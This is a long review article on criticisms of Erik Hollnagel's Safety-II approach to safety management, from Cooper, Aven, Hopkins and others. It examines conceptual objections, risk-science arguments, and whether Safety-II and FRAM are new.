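# Critiques of Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II by Dominic Cooper, Terje Aven and others

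## What Safety-II claims and who has criticised it

Safety-II is an approach to safety management that the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed in the early 2010s. Its central idea is that organisations should study and support the work that goes right, which is most of their work, as well as trying to prevent what goes wrong. It grew out of resilience engineering, a research field of the 2000s that studied how systems keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. The approach has a following in health care, air traffic management and industrial safety. Its critics variously argue that its definition of safety is incoherent, that earlier researchers already had its ideas, and that nobody has shown that it makes work safer.

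### Two definitions of safety

Hollnagel used the name Safety-I for the view he wanted to move away from, which defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II defines it as a state in which as many things as possible go right, and as a system's "ability to succeed under varying conditions". Hollnagel set out the distinction in a 2014 book. Hollnagel, the emergency physician Wears and the health systems researcher Braithwaite gave a shorter version in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), a white paper for health care. It adapts a 2013 text with the same definitions, *From Safety I to Safety II White Paper*, which Hollnagel and three co-authors wrote for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

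The two definitions seem equivalent, because if one operation in 10,000 fails, then 9,999 succeed, and changing one number changes the other. Hollnagel and colleagues use these figures, and their first point is that failures get nearly all the attention. Regulators demand reports on the one failure, investigators look for its cause, and dedicated databases store the results, while hardly anyone studies the 9,999 successes.

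Their second point, which matters more to their argument, is about causes. They describe Safety-I as assuming that a system can be taken apart into components, each of which either works or fails. Failure then has a cause of its own, and safety management consists of "find and fix". They accept this reasoning for machines but reject it for people and organisations, whose performance varies in quality and rarely stops altogether the way a pump does.

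### Everyday adjustments

They replace it with the claim that success and failure both come from the adjustments people make all the time to get their work done. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), Hollnagel gives a hospital example. Nurses in some Australian studies had their equipment and computers on trolleys. The rules required them to bring the trolley everywhere, but they could not take it into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds.

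Suppose a nurse leaves the trolley in the corridor, reads a dose off the screen there, and remembers it until she reaches the bedside. On nearly every shift, the patient gets the right drug on time. Then one night a colleague interrupts her at the door and she gives the wrong dose. A Safety-I investigator would identify leaving the trolley outside as the cause and recommend reminding staff of the rule against it. Hollnagel would point out that she also left it outside on the nights when she gave the right dose. He would argue that to understand the error, investigators first need to understand how the job usually gets done and why the rule makes it harder.

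The trolley rule is an example of what Hollnagel calls work-as-imagined, the work as managers, designers and regulators plan it or believe it happens. The corridor habit is an example of work-as-done. Hollnagel and colleagues think the two always differ, because no one can specify in advance everything a complicated job requires. They mention health departments with more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and clinical guidelines of fifty pages or more for complaints as common as headache. A clinician who always followed all of them would have almost no time left for patients.

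Time and information are usually short, so the adjustments are approximate, but they are mostly good enough. On this account, things go wrong when several ordinary variations coincide. Some of the conditions behind these variations may last only a day, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments over resources. Such causes have vanished by the time anyone looks, so an investigator can only reconstruct them. Hollnagel's method for this kind of analysis is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps a system's functions and how variation in one can affect the others.

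The white paper concludes from this that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". It argues that if the same variability produces both good and bad outcomes, a manager who suppresses it loses the good ones too. The paper accepts that some accidents come from plain malfunctions and applies its claim only to the rest, which it believes are increasing as work becomes more complex.

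### Counting what goes right

The new definition also changes how managers measure safety. Under Safety-I they count accidents, so they have less to count as safety improves. If there are no accidents, it is hard to argue that last year's safety budget did any good. Under Safety-II, every acceptable outcome is a sign of safety, and more of them means more safety.

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, quotes a passage from Hollnagel's 2014 book about how to define safety. The organisational theorist Karl Weick had called safety a "dynamic non-event", because nothing happens when people are safe. Hollnagel proposes to treat it as an event, such as a plane landing on time or people coming home unharmed. He says we can count these events, "at least if we make the effort". Haavik comments that the effort could be large, since someone would first have to develop methods for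 describing ordinary work. Hollnagel and colleagues concede that few typologies of success exist. They advise starting with frequent events, whether or not they are serious, because small and regular events are easier to understand and influence. They add that money spent this way improves everyday performance even if no accident was on its way, so an investment in safety is also an investment in productivity.

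The white paper's concept of safety still includes harm, which matters a good deal for the later dispute about definitions. Its three authors write, "A system is still deemed to be unsafe if adverse outcomes occur", and add that it is more important to understand how the system is safe when such outcomes do not occur.

### Whether Safety-I should stay

Hollnagel and his co-authors explicitly describe Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I, not a replacement for it, and they conclude that the way ahead is to combine the two. They think most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, or can at least be treated as simple without serious consequences, so many existing practices can continue. They ask safety managers to put some of their resources into looking at what goes well, while staying "sensitive to the possibility of failure".

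Other passages in the same document are harder to reconcile with this. The three authors warn that solutions based on Safety-I thinking can make things worse, and they write that "the world cannot be explained by cause-effect models". According to the glossary, Safety-II is achieved by making things go right "rather than by preventing them from going wrong", which does not sound like a complement to Safety-I. The explicit statements should probably count for more, since they answer the question directly and the others are mostly asides or slogans. But these passages give critics some basis for reading Safety-II as a call to abandon prevention.

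### The critics

The earliest critic in this debate is the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who had studied the gas plant explosion at Longford in Australia. In his 2014 article "Issues in safety science", he criticised resilience engineering as a field and argued that it was hard to tell apart from research on high reliability organisations, which began in the 1980s and studies hazardous organisations that have few accidents.

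Ben Ale of the Technical University Delft, Des Hartford of the power company BC Hydro and David Slater of Cardiff University come from engineering and risk analysis. They first presented their argument at a chemical engineers' conference (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019, *Variability*) and then reworked it for a medical journal (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2020, *Variability*). They want to use Safety-I and Safety-II together as a double safeguard, and they accept that people often have to bend rules to keep things moving. But they worry that if everyone expects operators to cope, the case for another barrier or further analysis will weaken, engineers will do less of both, and nobody will notice the decline until a disaster such as a bridge collapse.

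Ale and colleagues also ask whose success counts. When a Martinair aircraft crashed at Faro in Portugal, killing more than fifty people, the airport reopened within 24 hours, so as an airport it had coped very well. They conclude that an approach centred on keeping a system going tends to shift risk onto people outside the boundary the analyst has drawn. This seems a fair objection to careless use of Safety-II. It is less clear that it applies to the definition, given the sentence about adverse outcomes above, though that sentence also leaves open whose adverse outcomes count.

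Torgeir Haavik, of the Norwegian institute NTNU Social Research, reports the criticism more than he contributes to it. He lists the main complaints (vague concepts, little that is new, research mixed up with business) and writes that he takes no stance on them. He also remarks that the debate has in effect only one party, because Safety-I is Hollnagel's construct and hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label. Haavik published this in February 2021 without citing Dominic Cooper, whose attack on Safety-II had been online for almost four months.

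Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, joined the debate later that year. Aven (2021), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, discusses Hollnagel's two views and the rival proposal of Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, which treats safety as a matter of controlling hazards in whole systems. Aven's article dates from September 2021 but belongs to a 2022 volume, so both years appear in citations. Aven, a milder critic than Cooper, argues that the literature on all three approaches contains too little about risk, and he proposes bringing safety science and risk science together.

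### Cooper's paper and its target

The bluntest attack on Safety-II is Cooper's (2020) *The Emperor has no clothes: A critique of Safety-II*. Cooper argues that Safety-II has no clear concept, no new methods and no published evidence of results. The article went online in *Safety Science* on 24 October 2020 but reached a printed volume only in August 2022, so it may also be cited as Cooper (2022). It cites several works dated 2021, which may have been in press at the time or added in a later revision. Cooper's claim that no evidence exists therefore describes the literature of about 2020, not that of 2022.

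Cooper calls the article "very much a 'position paper'" and means it to start an academic debate that had so far been missing. It reports no new data and does not describe a systematic search of the literature. He also states that, to his knowledge, no academic had challenged these theories. That is not quite right, because Hopkins had done so six years earlier, and Cooper cites him later in the article.

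SHP's profile *Dominic Cooper* describes him as a chartered psychologist and as co-founder and chief executive of BSMS Inc., a safety consulting firm in Indiana. BSMS sells safety culture programmes built on his methods and advertises its expertise in behavioural safety, in which observers record how safely people work and give them feedback on the results. In the article, Cooper calls behaviour-based safety one of the most successful paradigms in the history of safety science, citing his own earlier work, and suggests that the people he is criticising might adopt a related method. He declares no known competing financial interests. His firm's name appears under the title, so he isn't hiding the connection, but many readers would expect a consultant reviewing a rival school to say more. His opponents also have things to sell, though neither side's commercial interests determine whether its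 arguments are good. Cooper notes that Sidney Dekker trademarked the name "Safety Differently".

More important for judging them is the question of whom they are about. Despite the subtitle, Cooper's target is a group of three approaches that he calls "New View", and they differ in ways he himself sets out:

- Safety-II, in his summary, is about the ability to succeed under expected and unexpected conditions, and about understanding why performance varies.
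- Human and Organizational Performance, associated with Todd Conklin, came out of the American nuclear industry. It expects people to make errors, defines safety as the presence of defences, and adds defences so that work can "fail safely".
- Safety Differently is Dekker's approach. It defines safety as the presence of positive capacities, such as a worker's ability to say no under production pressure, and it campaigns against safety bureaucracy, at times in the language of anarchism.

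Hollnagel rejects this grouping. On a page of his website titled *Resilience Engineering*, he writes that his idea about success and failure is "by no means the so-called 'new view'". Cooper briefly reports this objection but keeps the grouping, which has some support elsewhere. Dekker co-wrote *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020), which presents resilience engineering as a way to transform safety practice, and the trade magazine Safety+Health has said that Safety-II is known as the "new view".

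The grouping affects the whole article. Cooper organises his main section around twelve propositions taken not from Hollnagel but from Gantt and Green, two practitioners who promote the New View. Some are recognisably Hollnagel's too, such as the gap between planned and actual work, but others, such as the preference for lean management systems, play no part in the 2015 white paper. In his passages on anarchy, Cooper is responding to Dekker. He says that Hollnagel, like Dekker, wants companies to stop managing safety or to hand it over entirely to the workforce, but the white paper gives managers a good deal to do, including anticipating developments, providing resources, and going to see how people work.

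Cooper's demand for injury figures is a less obvious case. In a table of what each approach is for, he ticks injury reduction and the prevention of harm for Conklin and for Dekker, but leaves both blank for Safety-II. Hollnagel should still have to meet the demand, because he and his colleagues present Safety-II as a way to reduce harm. They open their white paper with the number of patients whom health care harms, and warn that it will rise "unless we find new and better ways to improve safety". It is therefore reasonable to ask them whether fewer patients come to harm under Safety-II.

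## Arguments about the concept: Cooper and Aven

Cooper and Aven both criticize Safety-II as a concept, apart from whether it reduces injuries. Cooper argues that the idea undermines itself. Aven thinks it leaves out information people need before they call an activity safe. Cooper's arguments are more sweeping and mostly fail as he states them, but each leaves a smaller point that Hollnagel's supporters have to answer.

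### Is resilience only a by-product?

In 2006 Hollnagel and David Woods, another founder of resilience engineering, wrote that safety is something a system does and not something it has. Hollnagel later called safety an epiphenomenon. That means a by-product, something that arises from a process but has no effect on it, like the noise of an engine. He concluded that organisations should concern themselves with working safely, not with safety as such. Cooper turns this reasoning against him:

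1. According to Hollnagel, safety is the wrong thing to manage, because it is a by-product of what a system does and not a property of the system.
2. Resilience is a by-product of what a system does, too.
3. Safety-II is about resilience.
4. Safety-II therefore has the defect that Hollnagel finds in safety.

In the body of the article, Cooper takes this argument little further than complaining that resilience engineers have replaced one non-property with another. But Cooper draws a much stronger conclusion in the article's highlights, that "Safety-II cannot exist as a concept".

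Resilience engineers accept part of the second premise. *Resilience Engineering* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's first twenty years, reports that researchers now treat resilience as a "verb", a term Woods used in 2018. It also cites Hollnagel's view that resilience characterises a system's performance, not the system itself. But even if resilience is something a system does, it need not be a by-product of the system's activity. If a ward sister calls in extra nurses before a busy night, calling them in is the resilient performance. It also changes how the night goes, which an epiphenomenon, as Cooper defines the word, could not do.

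Even if resilience were a by-product, the conclusion in the highlights would not follow without the further premise that only properties of systems can be concepts, and that premise is false. A railway's punctuality is a by-product of how people run the trains and maintain the track, but its meaning is clear, and the railway can measure it and try to improve it.

Cooper has a point about consistency. Hollnagel and Woods had denied that safety is a property of a system, but Cooper notices that Hollnagel defines Safety-II as an "ability", which is something a system has. Hollnagel's admirers are no more consistent. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, credit the field with reframing safety as "a property of healthcare systems".

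The obvious solution is to distinguish an ability from its exercise, as being able to swim differs from swimming. Hollnagel had a basis for this distinction by 2011, well before Cooper wrote, in the four "potentials" he said an organisation can build up: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Managers would work on these, and resilient performance would result. But a conventional safety manager can say the same about machine guards and training, because she manages them and safety results. Calling safety an epiphenomenon therefore gives no reason to prefer Safety-II, and Hollnagel's case would be better without that claim.

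### Defining what goes right

Cooper takes his next objection from Leveson, who argues that nobody can tell whether an operation went right in terms of safety without first saying what would count as going wrong. If "right" only means "not wrong", Safety-II has the same subject as Safety-I, described in opposite terms. Cooper also cites a 2019 article by Haavik and co-authors for the related claim that anyone who studies what goes right must already understand what goes wrong.

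The premise about meaning looks correct. Hollnagel wants as many "intended and acceptable outcomes" as possible, and nobody can apply the word "acceptable" without some idea of what is unacceptable. To record the nurse's shift as a success, someone has to know what a wrong dose is. Hollnagel (2014) argued in *Is safety a subject for science?* that researchers should define safety by what happens when it is present. That is a reasonable ambition, but they would still need to name the harms to recognise when safety is present.

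It doesn't follow that Safety-II is Safety-I under another name. Doctors can hardly define health without mentioning disease, but following ten thousand healthy people for years is different research from doing post-mortems and produces different findings. The word "intended" also adds a requirement beyond avoiding accidents. An airline that cancelled all its winter flights would have no crashes that winter, a perfect record under Safety-I, but none of those flights would have had its intended outcome.

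Some supporters had addressed part of this objection before Cooper raised it. Steven Shorrock, a co-author of the EUROCONTROL white paper, wrote *What Safety-II isn't* for the website Safety Differently in about 2014. In it, he says that perhaps the most common misconception about Safety-II is that it is only about success. He describes it as being about "the whole distribution", from disasters and near misses through routine work to exceptionally good performance. He thinks Safety-I has largely been limited to the accidents at one end.

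This answers the claim about knowledge, because anyone who studies the whole distribution also studies the failures. But it makes it harder to see what Safety-I adds. Shorrock answers that Safety-I and Safety-II differ in their assumptions, for instance about whether people are a hazard or whether analysts can break a system down into parts. He would keep many of the old practices but question the assumptions behind them.

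Hollnagel sometimes separates success from failure more sharply. In *A day when (Almost) nothing happened*, Hollnagel, Laursen and Sørensen (2021) reason that "something cannot go well and fail at the same time", and propose learning from the days that go well. They published this in December 2021, fourteen months after Cooper's article went online, but they direct it at the general habit of learning from accidents, not at him. Their own case makes the quoted claim look too simple. A computer breakdown removed most of the information in an air traffic system, and almost nothing happened. The computer failed and the people coped on the same day, so whether the day was a success depends on which outcome the researchers choose to examine.

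The word "intended" creates a more serious difficulty. Shorrock writes that Safety-II is not just about safety and that he sees it as really about effectiveness. Cooper notes that by 2020 Hollnagel was promoting "synesis", a single management system for safety, quality and production. If Safety-II covers more than safety, then some of what Hollnagel counts as success is not safety. For example, cancelling the winter flights would be terrible for the airline but not unsafe.

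### The boundary of failure

Cooper's third argument is about what happens when an organisation puts these ideas into practice:

1. Resilience engineers want organisations to work close to the point of failure.
2. Organisations that work there will sometimes fail.
3. After each failure they add controls to stop it happening again.
4. The controls accumulate and make the organisation rigid and bureaucratic, which is the condition that the New View was meant to cure.

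He calls this a threat-rigidity cycle, borrowing a term from organisational research. For the last step he relies on a 2008 study by Morel and colleagues, who wrote that making systems safer always adds constraints, almost always at the expense of their ability to adapt.

The first premise rests on a phrase not from Hollnagel but from another researcher, Pillay, who in 2017 described resilience engineering as "operating as close as possible to the boundaries of failure". Cooper quotes this more than once, and in his abstract he turns it into a much stronger claim, "repeatedly testing the boundary limitations of systems until a failure occurs". He takes the idea of failing often and safely from Human and Organizational Performance. He quotes nothing from Hollnagel to support either idea.

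Hollnagel's and Woods's writings, however, give people reasons to find out where the boundary is and keep some distance from it. In the 2013 white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues want risk assessment to identify the conditions in which variability "can become difficult or impossible to monitor and control". Cooper's own summary of FRAM includes dampening variability that could lead to unwanted outcomes. Woods, in a theory published in 2018, assumes that everyone's capacity to adapt is finite, so people need to notice when they are about to run out of it.

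Cooper illustrates the philosophy with a deep-sea skipper who keeps fishing as conditions worsen. Dekker had already used fishing as a warning in 2019. According to Herrera and colleagues, he pointed out that the case for flexibility in fishing is about accepting danger, and that it is a trap to assume that local adaptations promote safety.

The argument also combines premises from people who disagree with one another. Le Coze (2022), in *The ‘new view’ of human error*, identifies three separate programmes under that label, and three versions of it in Dekker's work alone. Cooper's cycle has some force against Human and Organizational Performance, which by his account adds more defences after an accident, but very little against Hollnagel. Hollnagel attributes the "find and fix" routine of adding a control after every failure to Safety-I, so the remark from Morel and colleagues supports Hollnagel's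 complaint at least as well as Cooper's.

Cooper thinks the two philosophies can be at least partly reconciled. Drawing on the psychologist Michele Gelfand's work on tight and loose cultures, he suggests that one gas facility could have a strict regime where there is sour gas and a looser one in the offices. This seems sensible, but whoever decides which areas get the strict regime has to judge how likely a failure is in each place and how bad it would be.

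### Aven's concept of risk

Aven has spent much of his career on questions of that kind. In his 2021 article, he argues that ideas from risk science help people understand Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III, decide when each is suitable, and apply them. He defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, or (C, U), rather than as the probability of an accident. A company that starts drilling a well does not know what will happen, so it faces risk whether or not anyone has done an assessment.

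The analysts' description of the risk is separate from the risk itself and can be wrong. In Aven's usual scheme, the description has three parts, written (C′, Q, K). C′ is the consequences the analysts choose to specify, Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability, and K is the knowledge that supports C′ and Q.

Many practitioners use a simpler formula, probability multiplied by consequences. It gives 0.1 expected deaths both for a one-in-ten chance of one death and for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths. The result is also the same whether the probability came from fifty years of records or from somebody's guess.

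In a 2025 podcast from the University of Stavanger, Aven uses commercial flying as an easy case. He puts recent rates at about 0.1 to 0.5 fatalities per million flights, based on a great deal of data, so people can conclude that flying is safe. Even here, someone has to judge that the old data are relevant to the next flight. Where data are poor, he would accept a statement such as "not likely, less than 1%, and the evidence is relatively weak", as long as the analysts also set out the evidence and the assumptions that might be wrong.

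### Two records of 999 in 1,000

A hypothetical comparison of two firms, each with a 99.9% success rate, shows what this adds to a count of successes. One firm sorts parcels, and 1,000 of its million runs failed, each delaying some parcels by a day. The other unloads tankers of toxic gas beside a town, and one of its 1,000 operations failed, killing a hundred people.

If the rates stay the same, the sorting firm can expect about one delay in its next 1,000 operations, and the gas firm about a hundred deaths. But the gas firm's failure rate is hardly known. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the sorting line's failures between about 0.94 and 1.06 per 1,000 runs. For the gas firm, the interval runs from about one failure in 40,000 operations to one in 180, so the expected deaths over the next 1,000 tankers could be as few as three or more than 550. Both intervals also assume that future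 operations will resemble past ones, so they would not reflect the added uncertainty if the gas firm had just replaced its experienced crew.

Hollnagel could fairly reply that he never meant anyone to compare a gas terminal with a parcel line just by counting outcomes. A hundred deaths are plainly an adverse outcome, and the terminal would be unsafe by the standard in his 2015 white paper. But his definition is based on acceptable outcomes, and the two firms have the same proportion of them. His advice to start with frequent events, serious or not, would do little to draw attention to the tanker that killed people.

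Part of Hollnagel's programme would help Aven, though. Hollnagel (2017) describes the uncounted successes as an unknown denominator, without which nobody can calculate a failure rate. Watching ordinary work is also a good way to check the assumptions behind a probability, such as whether operators close a valve when analysts assumed they would. So people using Safety-II could supply a good deal of what Aven puts under Q and K, but information about the severity of the consequences would have to come from somewhere else.

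### What a definition of safety needs

In the podcast, Aven sets three conditions for a definition of safety. It cannot refer only to success, because nobody can judge whether safety is high or low without knowing what a lack of success would be. It cannot refer only to the absence of undesirable events, because their severity matters too. It must also include uncertainty, and therefore risk.

Aven's condition about success is a criticism of resilience researchers, and it repeats the objection that Cooper took from Leveson. The condition about severity is an objection to Safety-I, at least as Hollnagel describes it, so Aven is not defending the approach that Hollnagel attacks. Someone who counts only failures will find one per thousand at both firms, and can't tell the firms apart any better than someone who counts successes.

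Aven sides with Leveson against Hollnagel. In his account, she asks whether it is more important for passengers to enjoy their flight than for planes not to crash, and warns that organisations may spend money on things that do nothing to prevent accidents. Aven agrees with Hollnagel that looking at what can go right "also has a value", but he thinks attention to what can go wrong is indispensable.

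The question about passengers is a little unfair, since Hollnagel's own examples of success are a plane landing on time and people coming home unharmed. But landing on time isn't the same as safety, and a crew anxious to land on time may take chances in bad weather. The warning about resources seems right.

One objection to the condition about uncertainty is that an aircraft with a hidden crack is unsafe whatever anyone believes about it. Aven's distinction between risk and its description partly answers this. The crack affects what will happen, and an analyst who honestly says that knowledge is weak warns readers that there may be cracks nobody has looked for. The condition applies to Safety-III too, because a claim that engineers have a hazard under control is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it.

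### Risk and resilience

Aven's later work is about whether resilience is a separate subject from risk. In *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience*, published a month after his article on the three approaches, Aven (2021) criticises a "resilience school" that limits risk to the loss of function an event causes and leaves out recovery. He argues that recovery is part of risk too. If two hospitals lost power in the same storm, and one had its generators running in ten seconds while the other waited six hours, the view he rejects would imply that they faced the same risk and differed only in resilience. Most people would rightly say that patients in the second hospital were at greater risk.

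Logan, Aven and colleagues (2022), in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience*, add that people who want to manage risk and resilience separately rely on an outdated idea of risk. Aven put it more strongly in the University of Stavanger podcast in 2025, arguing that it makes no sense to say resilience needs more attention than risk, because improving resilience is a way of managing risk.

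Aven concedes that traditional risk frameworks, such as ISO 31000, do not address resilience. He also accepts that a backup system can be effective even if nobody has worked out which event it will be needed for, and that no assessment covers every surprise, which is why he wants organisations to build resilience. But they cannot afford backups everywhere. A hospital group with one spare generator has to decide where to put it, and for that it needs at least a rough judgement of what might happen at each site and how bad it would be. A resilience engineer seems to need the same judgement.

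Aven and the resilience engineers may not mean the same thing by resilience. Aven describes it as keeping or regaining functions after a disturbance and returning quickly to something like the previous state. In 2015, Woods had distinguished four meanings of the word and placed the field's contribution in how systems stretch to meet surprises and stay able to adapt, rather than in how they rebound. Herrera and colleagues also include responding to opportunities as part of resilience.

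Aven could answer that the consequences in his definition may be good as well as bad. His concept of risk would then cover almost everything that Hollnagel wants to include in safety. Which field contains the other is largely a question of names, and the hospital group has to decide where to put the generator however that question is settled. Resilience researchers, whom Cooper suspects of "disciplinary imperialism" for moving into safety, might suspect Aven of the same thing.

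### Hollnagel's later position

Hollnagel does not seem to have published a direct reply to Cooper. His most recent book, *From Safety to Safely* (2026), moves from managing safety to managing "safely", and the publisher's description mentions neither Cooper nor Aven. One part of the book is called "The futility of accident investigation", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurances that much of Safety-I should stay.

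The change from noun to adverb suits his answer to the question about by-products, since "safely" describes how people do something, but it helps less with Aven's questions. If a crew has unloaded gas safely 999 times, it has done so with respect to some particular harm. Someone still has to say what that harm is, how bad it would be, and how much they can infer about the next unloading from the previous 999.

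## Comparison with earlier safety work: is Safety-II new?

Critics of Safety-II often say that it is nothing new, but they don't all mean the same thing. Hopkins thinks the theory is old, Cooper thinks the practices are old, and Haavik observes that Safety-I is Hollnagel's own label. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### The debt to high reliability research

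Hopkins (2014) wrote in *Issues in safety science* that resilience engineering is presented as new, although it is "hard to see in what way its 'precepts and concepts' depart from" the theory of high reliability organisations (HROs). Haavik quotes this sentence, citing page 9 of the article.

HRO researchers had studied success from the beginning. The original group, at Berkeley, studied work such as air traffic control and naval flight operations. They found that people's tasks and skills overlapped, so that one person could cover for another, and that a strict chain of command gave way to local decisions in a crisis. In 1999, seven years before the first book on resilience engineering, Weick and two colleagues described the outlook of such organisations under five headings, including "commitment to resilience".

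According to Haavik, resilience engineers have hardly answered Hopkins with factual arguments, and they have published a surprising amount with little or no reference to HRO research. But Hopkins also criticized the older HRO theory, complaining that nobody can identify actual HROs on which to test it.

Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, did find differences between HRO research and resilience engineering. HRO researchers look for what sets exceptionally safe organisations apart, so that others can copy it. Resilience engineers study all kinds of organisations and trace success and failure to the same everyday adjustments. Operators in many HROs avoid unfamiliar situations and follow procedures strictly, whereas resilience engineers have often recommended more variety in how people respond. HRO research also comes from political science and organisation theory, while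 resilience engineering comes from engineering and human factors.

These are mostly differences of emphasis, and some are smaller than they first appear. Roe and Schulman, who belong to the HRO tradition, studied how control room operators in the Californian electricity grid adapted from moment to moment. Haavik and colleagues also describe an attempt to apply HRO ideas in a children's intensive care unit. The unit's leaders gave bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions, but they had to keep defending the arrangement against the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old practices. Resilience engineers would probably have recommended giving nurses much the same training and authority.

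Work-as-done also has a precedent outside safety research. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers watched people at work in places such as London Underground control rooms and airline ground operations, and described skills that the formal procedures left out. Star and Strauss used the term "articulation work" for what people do to get things back on track after something unexpected. Haavik and colleagues call the link between these studies and resilience engineering obvious and strong, but say they seldom see resilience engineers cite them. The studies are arguably closer to Hollnagel's idea than anything in HRO theory.

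In *What is the full story behind safety I and safety II*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work about Hollnagel's 2014 book, Drew Rae and David Provan of Griffith University respond to people who find nothing new in a theory. Rae says that no theory is brand new, and that people compare a new idea with what they already know, so they notice the familiar parts and miss the rest. He adds that Hollnagel, Leveson, Dekker and Hopkins all draw on Jens Rasmussen, who explained accidents as the outcome of whole systems of people, technology and organisations, so simplifying their work too much leaves only Rasmussen's ideas and makes them all seem to agree.

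That is a fair warning, but anybody accused of repeating old ideas could give the same answer. It helps only if supporters can name what critics have missed, which is probably the claim that success and failure have the same origin. On his web page *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel explains that this was already the point of the 2006 book's remark that failure is "the flip side of success". This claim is more definite than the advice to learn from good organisations, and HRO researchers do not generally make it.

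### Cooper's comparison of practices

Cooper argues that traditional safety management already does what the New View proposes. His main examples belong to different approaches:

| Practice | Older versions | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing planned work with actual work | Work evaluation, job analysis and task analysis, from the mid-1960s | Mainly Safety-II |
| Measuring positives as well as accidents | Leading indicators, from the 1970s or 1980s | All three approaches |
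| Involving employees | Hazard reporting, joint investigations, safety committees | All three approaches |
| Pre-job briefings, pauses and debriefings | Toolbox talks and short risk checks | HOP |
| Authority to stop work | A right under European law from 1989 | Safety Differently |

Comparing planned and actual work matters most for Safety-II, and Cooper is right that the technique is old. A task analyst in the 1960s could have followed the nurse in the earlier example and noted that she left her trolley in the corridor. But Cooper goes too far in concluding that Safety-I and the New View are "identical in this respect". Provan and colleagues want safety staff to resist managers who simply demand that work conform to the plan, and to judge which local habits to support and which to discourage. An analyst who records the nurse's habit so that her manager can forbid it is using the same technique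 for a different purpose.

Leading indicators match Safety-II less closely. Cooper's examples include visible leadership, employee involvement and the rate at which companies complete corrective actions. These measure safety activity, whereas Hollnagel wants to count ordinary work that succeeds, such as planes landing on time. The nearest equivalent is the "percent-safe score" from behavioural safety, the share of observed behaviour that counts as safe. But someone has normally defined the safe behaviours beforehand, so an observer could easily miss a useful adjustment that is not on the list.

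Cooper says that the old and new approaches agree on employee involvement. The briefings and pauses are evidence against the novelty of Conklin's HOP, and the authority to stop work is evidence against the novelty of Dekker's approach. Dekker had in effect conceded that stop-work authority was not new almost a year earlier, in a paper he wrote with Provan and others. The paper lists promoting stop-work authority among the activities of Safety-I professionals and criticises it for shifting responsibility from managers to the front line.

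### A new perspective and a new job

Cooper also quotes Hollnagel and Poulstrup, who in 2012 described Safety-II as "a new perspective" on events and denied that it was a new discipline or practice. If they claim only a new perspective, the older practices on this list do not refute them. But Cooper also objects that a perspective gives companies no defined set of processes or tools for improving safety, and this objection is harder to answer.

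Provan and colleagues tried to answer this question in a paper published online in November 2019. They say that Safety-II had created practical difficulties for safety professionals, and that nobody in this literature had set out what a safety professional would do under it. They sum up conventional safety management as "plan and conform" and their alternative as "plan and revise". Their safety professional would spend time with crews doing ordinary work, and keep track of which specialists and equipment the company could move at short notice to a team under strain. When nobody understood a danger well enough, she would press for production to give way. She would also celebrate a tender the company had lost because its price included the cost of safety.

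This work is clearly different from doing audits and accident reports, though some good safety managers have always worked this way. But the authors call their account of the new role "more tentative" than their account of the old one, because they based it on their own reading of the theory, and they doubt that it reflects current practice. They also say that their alternative "is not a new idea" and builds on conventional control. Cooper was therefore wrong to suggest that supporters had nothing to propose, but in 2020 they had little experience of anyone doing the job they described.

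### FRAM as the exception

In his abstract, Cooper writes that the New View "entirely lacks any new associated practical methodologies". In his conclusion he makes the same claim but adds "apart from FRAM".

An analyst using FRAM works roughly as follows, with the nurse's shift as an example:

1. Identify the functions that the work needs, such as reading the prescription, preparing the drug and giving it.
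2. Describe how each function can vary. The nurse may read the dose at the bedside or remember it from the corridor.
3. Work out how the functions depend on one another, and how ordinary variations could combine. Remembering the dose is usually harmless, and so is a colleague's question, but the two together may not be.
4. Find ways to monitor these combinations, and to dampen the harmful ones or strengthen the useful ones.

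An analyst can use FRAM to study ordinary work without starting from an accident. Task analysts also study ordinary work, but FRAM puts more weight on how variations in different functions combine.

Cooper counts risk assessment and root cause analysis among the established methods of Safety-I, and both are forms of analysis. By that standard FRAM is a new method even if it only analyses work and does not improve it, so the word "entirely" in the abstract is wrong. The exception also matters more than Cooper allows, because FRAM belongs to Hollnagel, not to Conklin or Dekker, and of the three approaches Cooper groups together, Hollnagel's is the one he names in his subtitle.

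Cooper does try to connect FRAM to established safety methods. In a health care study that used FRAM, 39 of the 40 sources of variation concerned staff behaviour, and he suggests that behavioural methods like those he favours could deal with them. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Staff carry out most of the functions on a ward, so most of the variation will show up in what they do, whatever its cause. The nurse's corridor habit, for example, came from a rule about trolleys that she could not follow.

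### Is Safety-I an invented opponent?

Haavik points out that the label is Hollnagel's and writes that the people it describes have made few objections to it. Leveson does object, saying that Hollnagel's description bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

Hollnagel coined the name "Safety-I" himself, but that is no great fault. Adam Smith criticised "the mercantile system" even though merchants did not call it that. It matters more whether the description fits, and Provan and colleagues cite some evidence on this from a 2006 survey of 5,495 safety professionals in twelve countries. The tasks that most respondents performed in every country included checking compliance, writing procedures, investigating accidents and auditing behaviour, which looks much like Safety-I. But respondents also commonly assessed risks and inspected workplaces, which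 people can do before anything goes wrong. The survey covered what respondents did, so it provides little evidence of whether they believed that failures have different causes from successes.

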